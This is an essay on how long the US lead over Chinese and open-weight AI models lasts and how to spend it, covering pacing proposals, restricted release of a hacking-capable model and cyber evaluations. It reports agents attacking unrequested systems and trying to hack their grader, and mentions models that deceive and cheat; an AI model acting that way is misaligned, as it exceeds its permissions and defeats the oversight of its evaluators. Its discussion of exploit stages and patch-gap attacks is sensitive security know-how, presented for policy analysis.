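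Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms in American coal mining, steel, railways and brewing to begin using important new techniques. If AI took ten years to spread through an economy, a three-month head start would be 2.5% of that time. Mansfield adds that countries that start late tend to replace their old methods faster once they begin, which would shrink the advantage further.

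Ding thinks China is much worse at spreading technology through its economy than people usually assume, according to Lawfare's introduction to an interview with him, so his theory does not predict that China will win. If he is right, the United States could lose its lead in models and still gain more from AI than China does.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe propose judging whether a technology deserves a government's attention by multiplying three factors: how important the technology is, how far its wider effects extend beyond the companies or military services that invest in it, and how far those effects divide one nation's interests from another's. Medical research can score low on the last factor because its benefits spread easily to rival countries. By the same reasoning, a government gains less of an edge from an AI capability that its rival will have in three months. But Ding and Dafoe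 also describe technologies, such as stealth fighters, in which early leaders build up advantages that others find hard to match.

### The reply that AI can improve itself

The strongest objection to Ding is that AI can do the research that produces better AI. Electricity had to reach thousands of factories before it transformed an economy, and human engineers still had to design better generators. An AI laboratory can use a new model in its own research within days. The advantage could build up inside a few companies long before hospitals and manufacturers learn to use their products.

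In Sytsma's simulation, learning from wide use (the mechanism closest to Ding's) almost never produced extreme dominance without an intelligence explosion.

In the earlier example based on Mansfield's ratios, the leader launched a new generation every 12 months and the follower took 8.4 months to copy it. If AI cuts the leader's cycle to three months and copying speeds up by the same factor, the follower's lag falls to 2.1 months. But if copying still takes 8.4 months, the follower ends up almost three generations behind. To keep up, followers would have to automate their own research soon after the leader did, and have enough chips to benefit from it.

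The objection is weaker outside the laboratory. A better battery or missile designed by AI adds little to national power until it is built in large numbers, and factories take time to construct. AI could shorten these delays, for example by writing the software that fits it into an existing business, but it is less clear how it would speed up the negotiations, permits and retraining that also hold companies back. Ding's argument looks sound as long as wealth and military strength depend on these slow steps, but much weaker if AI soon runs the factories as well.

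### Following as a strategy

China's government has made AI adoption national policy. Premier Li Qiang announced the AI Plus programme in March 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for it that covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan sets targets for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are loose, since a phone with a built-in assistant might count towards them, and the plan does not require China to have the world's best model by either date.

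Cheap open-weight models suit this policy. A hospital or manufacturer can run one on its own machines, adapt it to its work, and avoid sending data to a foreign company. Developers abroad can build on the same models, which gives Chinese companies influence in markets where they might otherwise sell little. A leading American laboratory will struggle to charge much for its previous model when a free one is about as good, so it has less time to recover what it spent. The Chinese developer also gives up revenue and needs another source of money to train its next model.

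Following also saves scarce compute. Lieberman and Montgomery note that a shrewd follower can enter a market just as a standard design emerges and avoid repeating earlier experiments and mistakes. A Chinese laboratory with few chips can leave some of the compute-intensive exploration to American companies and concentrate on methods that have already worked. It then depends on its rivals to find those methods and on being able to learn what they found.

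Chinese leaders and developers show little sign of accepting second place. In 2017 the State Council set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. He said the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people spoke of. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was ultimately aiming for artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people.

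DeepSeek has already produced methods that others copy. In 2024 it published group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power, and researchers in many countries adopted it. But a Chinese laboratory that reached the frontier would lose the savings that come from following. It would have to pay for its own failed experiments, and if it kept publishing its methods and parameters, American laboratories could copy them for less than they cost to develop.

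## The case that a lead is time to be spent on safety and defence

A lead that rivals will soon close can still be valuable if the leader uses it to learn how to control powerful AI, or to fix weaknesses that many more people will be able to exploit once similar models are widely available. Learning how to control AI usually requires the leader to slow down. To get weaknesses fixed, it can be enough to give defenders a new model before the public gets it.

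Nuclear deterrence makes it less risky for a leader to spend its lead on safety and defence. Even a leader that uses up its whole lead or briefly falls behind can still retaliate, so it does not expose itself to a disarming attack.

### Slowing down while ahead

Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than one could. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity for pacing through international coordination. Amodei (2026) took up the idea that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had defended chip controls as a way to make the American lead last, and he still supports them, but he now wants to use part of that lead.

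Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

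When people first proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the work of getting AI to do what its developers intend. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these failures directly. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels.

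Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each could verify what the other was doing.

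In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei turns this into principles for legislation. One is a speed limit, under which a company that developed a significantly better model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve later models. A regulator could lengthen the wait. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

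Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

### The AI Futures Project's plan

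The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, wants to slow American companies much more, and its plan does not depend on a deal with China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with a temporary pause on making models more capable, if the danger is close. The government would then let training resume under one of two rules.

The first rule sets minimum shares of compute. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making its models more capable. It would publish the results of the safety research and most of the code. A company that secretly used the safety share to improve its models would therefore pay the whole cost, while its competitors would get the benefits.

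The second rule would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. It would slow progress less than the compute rule early on, and more later. Lifland and his colleagues see this as an advantage because they think extra time is most valuable late in the process, when mistakes are more dangerous and better models can help with safety research.

Eventually they would like independent assessors to estimate the risk each company is running, and the government to set a limit. Their example limit is about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which they admit is enormously high. They consider this the best system if done well, but companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

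They are confident that strong pacing should start at the latest when AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start now. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) set out a more specific version. From January 2027, each company would spend at most 15% of its compute on making models more capable, compared with 64% in the paper's example of a company today. An independent auditor would check each company's figures.

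The table shows how much time the group thinks each measure would gain. The figures for the first three measures are medians with wide uncertainty, taken from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait before new models help with AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
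| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year before the intelligence explosion |

The six-week delay gains so little because research continues during it, so the later run can presumably use better methods. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect, but the model would have to be badly wrong to support Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial". The estimate for the 60–90-day wait is generous, since it assumes the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significantly better models.

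### What a year could achieve

Amodei wants researchers to use an extra year or two to make models safer, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Larsen and Dean expect to gain about a year, which they think is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up something more durable, such as the international agreement their group has proposed.

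Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI helping them, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

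If Lifland is right, a leader will not solve alignment in the months it has, even if it works on nothing else, and should spend much of that time negotiating. Amodei's estimate is more hopeful, but even an extra year or two is longer than the present American lead, so the United States probably could not slow down for that long by itself and stay ahead.

### Whether the leader would be overtaken

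One objection is that a leader that slows down may lose its place. If a Chinese developer passed the American ones, the most powerful models would belong to a company outside American law, and the rules that slowed American companies would not cover the most dangerous work. The United States would also have given up its influence over how the world builds AI.

Lifland and his colleagues reply that the follower would slow down too. They put the raw American lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, because China would have less to distil and fewer new methods to copy. *America First*, an essay on Substack, likewise argues that pacing American models would probably slow open models elsewhere. If China still came close, the United States could speed up again.

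That last reply works only if American officials would notice in time. A Chinese laboratory does not have to release its best model, and tests of a model's ability are often inaccurate. The government would also have to drop its restrictions quickly, perhaps while the risks that led to them were getting worse. A sensible plan would therefore stop spending the lead some months before it ran out, which leaves less than a year for safety work.

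Poor security strengthens the case for pacing. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so if they rushed to build superhuman AI, China might soon steal it. Lifland and his colleagues think that slowing down while improving security could give the United States a larger lead later, when models are more dangerous. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the present lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight.

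Parrack also argues that compute gives the United States a more durable advantage than its lead of a few months in research. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China put half its compute into research and an American company matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for running AI in the economy and the armed forces. Pacing might not slow progress much, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

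The advantage is smaller for individual laboratories. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. This implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If both laboratories put 64% of their compute into making models more capable, and the American one then cut its share to 15%, it would have about 0.8 times as much compute for this work as the Chinese laboratory and would advance about 0.9 times as fast. Its better models might make up the difference, but the Chinese laboratory could also copy some of its results.

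These numbers suggest that a 15% cap would be sustainable for a while, though not indefinitely. The balance would be worse if China pooled its compute in one project while American companies kept working separately, or if export controls failed. Parrack considers both possibilities. Amodei also relies on measures to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

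A single company has much less time to spend. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic on LessWrong, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead available for alignment research when it needs that time. This seems plausible, since OpenAI's best model is roughly level with Anthropic's. A company that paused alone would soon fall behind its American competitors, even if the United States remained ahead of China. Most of the national lead can therefore be spent only through rules or agreements that cover all the leading laboratories.

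### Helen Toner's adaptation buffer

A leader can also use its time to help other people prepare, without slowing its own research. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, developed this idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She responds to people who want to keep advanced AI out of most people's hands because they fear it will help terrorists attack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons. She thinks making good use of what she calls adaptation buffers is more realistic and less authoritarian.

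An adaptation buffer is the interval between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability. According to the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Helen Toner, society needs this time to build resilience against misuse. The interval exists partly because the first model with a new ability is expensive to make. In his defence of chip controls, Amodei described a trend in which the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in two years. Many more groups could then afford to build one, and if any of them released the parameters, anyone could download it.

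*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a related distinction between changing what AI systems can do and preparing society for systems that can do it. The first includes pacing development and building safeguards into a model. The second, which might mean repairing software, still helps after a dangerous capability has spread. The paper treats the two as complements, and slower progress at the frontier does give people longer to prepare.

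The buffer ends when criminals and small groups can use the capability. That might be well after a Chinese laboratory has it, so the buffer could outlast the American lead over China. But several Chinese developers release their models' parameters, so the two can end almost together.

The time a lead provides may go unused. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Software companies can act faster than legislatures, so cybersecurity is one of the more promising uses of a short lead.

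### Claude Mythos Preview and the race to fix software

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and restricted access to selected organisations. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders the model early so they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI has a comparable programme called Daybreak.

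The restriction allowed the buffer to begin before the public had access. With an ordinary release, defenders and attackers get a new model on the same day, although the company can try to block harmful requests. With a restricted release, defenders can work while most attackers still have only weaker models. Competitors who cannot use the model also have fewer chances to distil it.

The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, in August, four months after Mythos Preview. Researchers at Epoch AI then tested whether it could exploit the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported in October that GLM 5.3 had produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October.

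Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attack took 12. They spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation and early tests, so a newcomer might have needed more than $1,000 to repeat an attack. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success, though they caution that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attack or defence overall.

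This kind of attack used to require a skilled person with plenty of time, or special access to a frontier model. For this skill, the buffer after Mythos Preview lasted at most about four months if GLM 5.3 could already do the work when it came out, or about six months if counted to the October demonstration. The experiment does not show that GLM 5.3 matched Mythos Preview at hacking in general. Later sections cover broader measurements of the cyber lag by British and American government testers. Ament and colleagues thought Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters were due in early November, might be even better at this kind of work.

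Defenders were also making progress. The Epoch researchers reported a previously unknown flaw in Firefox to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. In November OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla had begun to distribute updates. OpenAI also said the model had developed 948 working exploits for Linux, so the same abilities would be valuable to an attacker.

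### Who gained more from the interval

Defenders used part of the interval, but they seem to have become better at finding flaws than at getting fixes to users. Seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a newer model could still find dozens of unknown flaws in a major browser. The earlier work did not necessarily fail, because each generation of models may find flaws that the previous one missed. But a single head start is unlikely to leave software secure, and defenders will need early access again each time models improve.

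Finding more flaws can even help attackers for a short time. They can learn where to look from a published fix, and users' computers remain vulnerable until the fix reaches them. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but a fix published just after one update may not reach users for almost seven days. An attacker who needs two days to work out how to exploit the flaw would then have about five days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to send out, and shortening the time between testing and release.

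Defenders probably gained more than attackers from the months of restricted access. They had the stronger models first, and someone who downloaded GLM 5.3 in August could not exploit flaws that defenders had already fixed on users' computers. The Epoch study shows what an attacker could have done, but it is not evidence that criminals did it. The defenders' advantage is likely to be smaller, and might reverse, for hospital equipment, factory controllers and other machines whose owners install updates late or not at all.

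Several kinds of data would give a firmer answer:

- the number of serious flaws that organisations found with early access, and the dates when fixes reached most users;
- the number of those flaws that criminals or foreign states exploited, and whether they did so before or after the fix came out;
- the same figures for similar software whose developers had no early access;
- the results of tests in which each new open-weight model tries to find the same flaws without seeing the fixes.

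If open-weight models could find most of the flaws by themselves within a few months, early access probably prevented attacks. If they could not, some of the published fixes may have revealed flaws that attackers would otherwise have missed, and the benefit would depend on how quickly users installed the updates.

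## How far behind the follower is

Estimates made in 2026 put the follower between five weeks and ten months behind. Five weeks would give defenders almost no time with a new model before attackers had one as good, while ten months would allow several rounds of finding and fixing flaws. Most of the spread comes from the choice of which models to compare and which tests to use.

### From scores to months

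Raschka's method of matching release dates works on any scale of ability, but the result can be misleading, as scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) show (Epoch AI, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first American model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored about 153.5. By this method, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

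But Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Kimi, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had already come close to Kimi's score in August, with 150.0. If American models improved steadily between those two releases, they passed Kimi's 151.6 in late September, and the lag was nearly seven months.

The average lag in months also doesn't match the average gap in points. In May, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points. The top score on the index has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months. GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5, and OpenAI released it eight and a half months later. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a similar mismatch, with a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

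Matching dates tends to give the shorter estimate of the lag because it counts from the leader's first model at or above the follower's score, although the leader's research had passed that score some time before. A trend line avoids this problem, but it smooths over the jumps in progress.

The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would put the model more than eight months behind, while one at the top would put it ahead of every American model in Epoch's data on the day it came out. Other models have intervals of similar width that are skewed in the same direction, so the scores probably share much of their error, and a comparison between two models is more reliable than the width of the intervals implies.

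A lag also depends on the day it is measured. Raschka measures most models on the day their parameters came out, when their lag is smallest. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. In *Prediction*, Dborin had extended earlier trends and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December.

Some comparisons cannot be converted into months. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026 put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena. The site's ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, so only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If the ratings are around 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Producing that lead might have taken a few weeks of research or many months.

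### Chinese models and open-weight models

The lag of Chinese models and the lag of open-weight models are the same only when the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best Chinese model is open-weight, though people often treat them as one number. In July 2024, one of the strongest open-weight models was Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind when it came out, according to Raschka. Its developer, Meta, is American, so that figure doesn't measure the lag of Chinese models.

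The best open-weight model today, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. An American company that wants to run a model on its own machines therefore gives up about three months of progress if it refuses to use a Chinese one.

The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag can differ even for a single model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Counted from 23 October, the model was 52 days behind on Raschka's scale. Other Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, never became open-weight. The open-weight lag is the relevant one for someone worried about criminals, because anyone can download those models and strip out their safeguards. A government worried about China needs the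 Chinese lag, which includes models whose weights China's developers don't release.

Epoch AI has the longest series on China, tracking the best Chinese and American models since 2023, with data through December 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. Most other measurements concern open-weight models, and two of them cover only hacking. One is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The other is Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which bases its estimate on Epoch's index of cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's studies, also includes a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

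| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 on average since 2023 (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models and the frontier, ECI | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4–7 (6–10 through most of 2025) |
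| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, Artificial Analysis index | 3 |

The first two rows cover almost the same date but do not contradict each other, because one is an average over nearly three years and the other includes open-weight models from any country.

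### Kimi K3 on general tests

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and people soon argued about whether China had caught up. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 objected in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the list had no tests of hacking or long documents and hardly any serious mathematics. Vision tests and agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, made up 24 of the 35.

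The analyst then computed the lag in several ways. On Artificial Analysis's main index, the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months by matching dates and 2.9 months by trend lines. On the ECI, using a preliminary score based on early results, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months by matching dates and 6.1 months by trend lines. The longest estimate is about five times the shortest, even though all of them are for the same model in the same week.

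The choice of index matters more here than the choice of method. Agentic tasks and short coding problems carry 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 considers a measure of everyday usefulness. The ECI gives more credit for success on harder tests. Kimi K3 did poorly on one of the hardest, the advanced mathematics problems in FrontierMath, scoring below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

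### The British and American hacking test

Kimi K3 was much further from the frontier in a joint test by the two governments' institutes. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of task.

The first was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage: reaching the faulty code, crashing the program, reading and writing the program's memory at will, controlling what the program does next, and finally running the attacker's code.

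In a study of cyberattack ability, Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) had judged to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, scored 24% in the same study.

These percentages understate the difference, because Kimi K3 earned all its credit on the earlier stages. It never reached the last stage, running its own code, in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 of them on average. An attacker needs that stage to take over a computer. Kimi K3 may have had some ability that the test missed, since a model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail all 41 tasks about 5% of the time, but it was far below the leaders' rate of almost half.

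The second task, called "The Last Ones", was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% |
| Tasks on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 |
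| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 (the two best models) |

Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from that success that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal, who can make many attempts.

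The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a route to the end. The institutes also ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone.

The test used American models with their safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do. Ordinary customers cannot switch those safeguards off, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The test is therefore good evidence about the gap in ability between the American and Chinese models, but the gap in what an ordinary criminal could do with them was smaller, and such a criminal may even have been able to do more with the Chinese model.

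GLM-5.3 soon beat Kimi K3's zero, the previous Chinese record. It can build complete attacks by itself, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a report for Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Mythos Preview, the first model that could do this, came four months earlier. Barry gives GLM-5.3 a longer lag of six to seven months because his figure comes from an index, which measures performance across many tasks. A model can pass a threshold four months after the leader and still do worse than the leader did on most of the tasks beyond it.

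The latest British result, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), points to a similar lag. It compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi K3.1 Pro from October, so the lag was four to five months. The institute thinks the lag has "broadly held" since July. Neither model completed the hardest network.

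Moonshot may have made its model worse at hacking on purpose. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company told reporters that it had cut hacking data before releasing the parameters. If so, a hacking test partly measures what a developer chose to teach, and Moonshot could probably build a more dangerous model than the one it released.

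### Public and private tests

In spring 2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Developers can see a public benchmark's questions, which may end up in the training data even if nobody intends it. They can also train models on very similar tasks until the score goes up. Keeping the questions private makes both harder.

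CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern in a single model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, V4 was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

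pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. A fit to all the results gives each model one score, even if some tests are much harder than others. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the evaluation, scored 1,260. This means that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance.

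The results on individual tests show where the lag comes from.

| Test | Availability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs into another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

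V4 is close to the American models on the public tests and far behind on the other two. Leaked questions could explain the difference, but the public tests are also easier. As with MMLU in 2024, scores near the maximum would make the lag look short even if no questions had leaked.

CAISI is part of the US government, which might like to see a long American lead. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

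Private tests can exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. American developers have also had some access to a few tests that were meant to be private, which may have raised their models' scores. These problems could explain part of the difference of about four months between the lag on public benchmarks and the lag on private ones, but CAISI ran V4 on machines it rented itself and still found a long lag.

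Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, are more optimistic about the followers. They divide the recent history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and ask how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. Matching OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models, took 8.5 months. In the current era of agentic models, matching Claude Opus 4.5 took 4.8 months and matching GPT-5.2 took 6 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

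Three eras are a small sample for a trend, and most of the tests are public. Kimi K3 may rank above Claude Fable 5 on their own combined score for the latest era, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this mismatch to the better products Anthropic has built around its model and to how easily developers can train for public benchmarks.

### The kind of task and the money spent on it

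The lag varies by field. In late 2025 the best Chinese model was Kimi K2 Thinking, and CAISI compared it with GPT-5, which was three months older. Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher on one mathematics contest, with 93.1% against 91.8%, but much lower on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with 40.0% against 73.5%.

The lag also tends to be longer on longer tasks. On 70 short hacking tasks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 level with American models released four months earlier. In the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched the newer Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

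A model's score also depends on how much computation it is allowed to use on each problem. The Decoder (2026) describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured how long a hacking task models could handle, in hours of expert work. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The best models' limit had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so using five times as many tokens raised the limit as much as about ten months of progress. Open models trailed by 5.7 months. A follower that uses many tokens could therefore match a leader that uses few, although the leader can use more as well.

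Testers usually give every model the same number of tokens, but tokens from Chinese models are much cheaper. At advertised prices, one full attempt on the company network cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Claude, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts would shorten the lag on tasks where failure is partly bad luck, but would help much less where the model always gets stuck at the same step.

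### Models that laboratories have not released

All these measurements count from a model's release, but laboratories finish training well before that. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also estimate that Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5, which is probably a smaller model derived from Mythos.

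Chinese developers also need time between training and release, so only the difference between the two delays affects the lag. If American laboratories hold a finished model for four months and Chinese ones hold theirs for one, a three-month lag between releases means a six-month lag between finished models. The correction is probably smaller for most models. scaling01 guesses that more thorough American safety testing adds about a month.

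The analyst scaling01 estimated Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview at 161 on the ECI, against 155.5 for Kimi K3. Counting this unreleased model increases the American lead in points but doesn't change the lag, because other American models had reached Kimi K3's level long before. An unreleased model would change the lag only if it was the first to reach the follower's level.

A laboratory's own researchers can have a model months before its release, so the release date is the wrong one to use when assessing whether a short lead can be made to last. The lead that might help a laboratory get further ahead is therefore probably longer than the published figures. But defenders get nothing from a model that only its developer can use, so their head start begins when they receive access.

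### What the measurements agree on

American models lead on every broad measure. Most recent lags are between three and eight months, with the shorter ones coming mainly from public tests that favour everyday usefulness and the longer ones from private tests. No current measurement is close to the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028. The four to eight months that Lifland and his colleagues assume looks about right for the general ability of released Chinese models. Raschka's three months is more likely to be too short than too long, since American laboratories probably reached the same scores in private before September.

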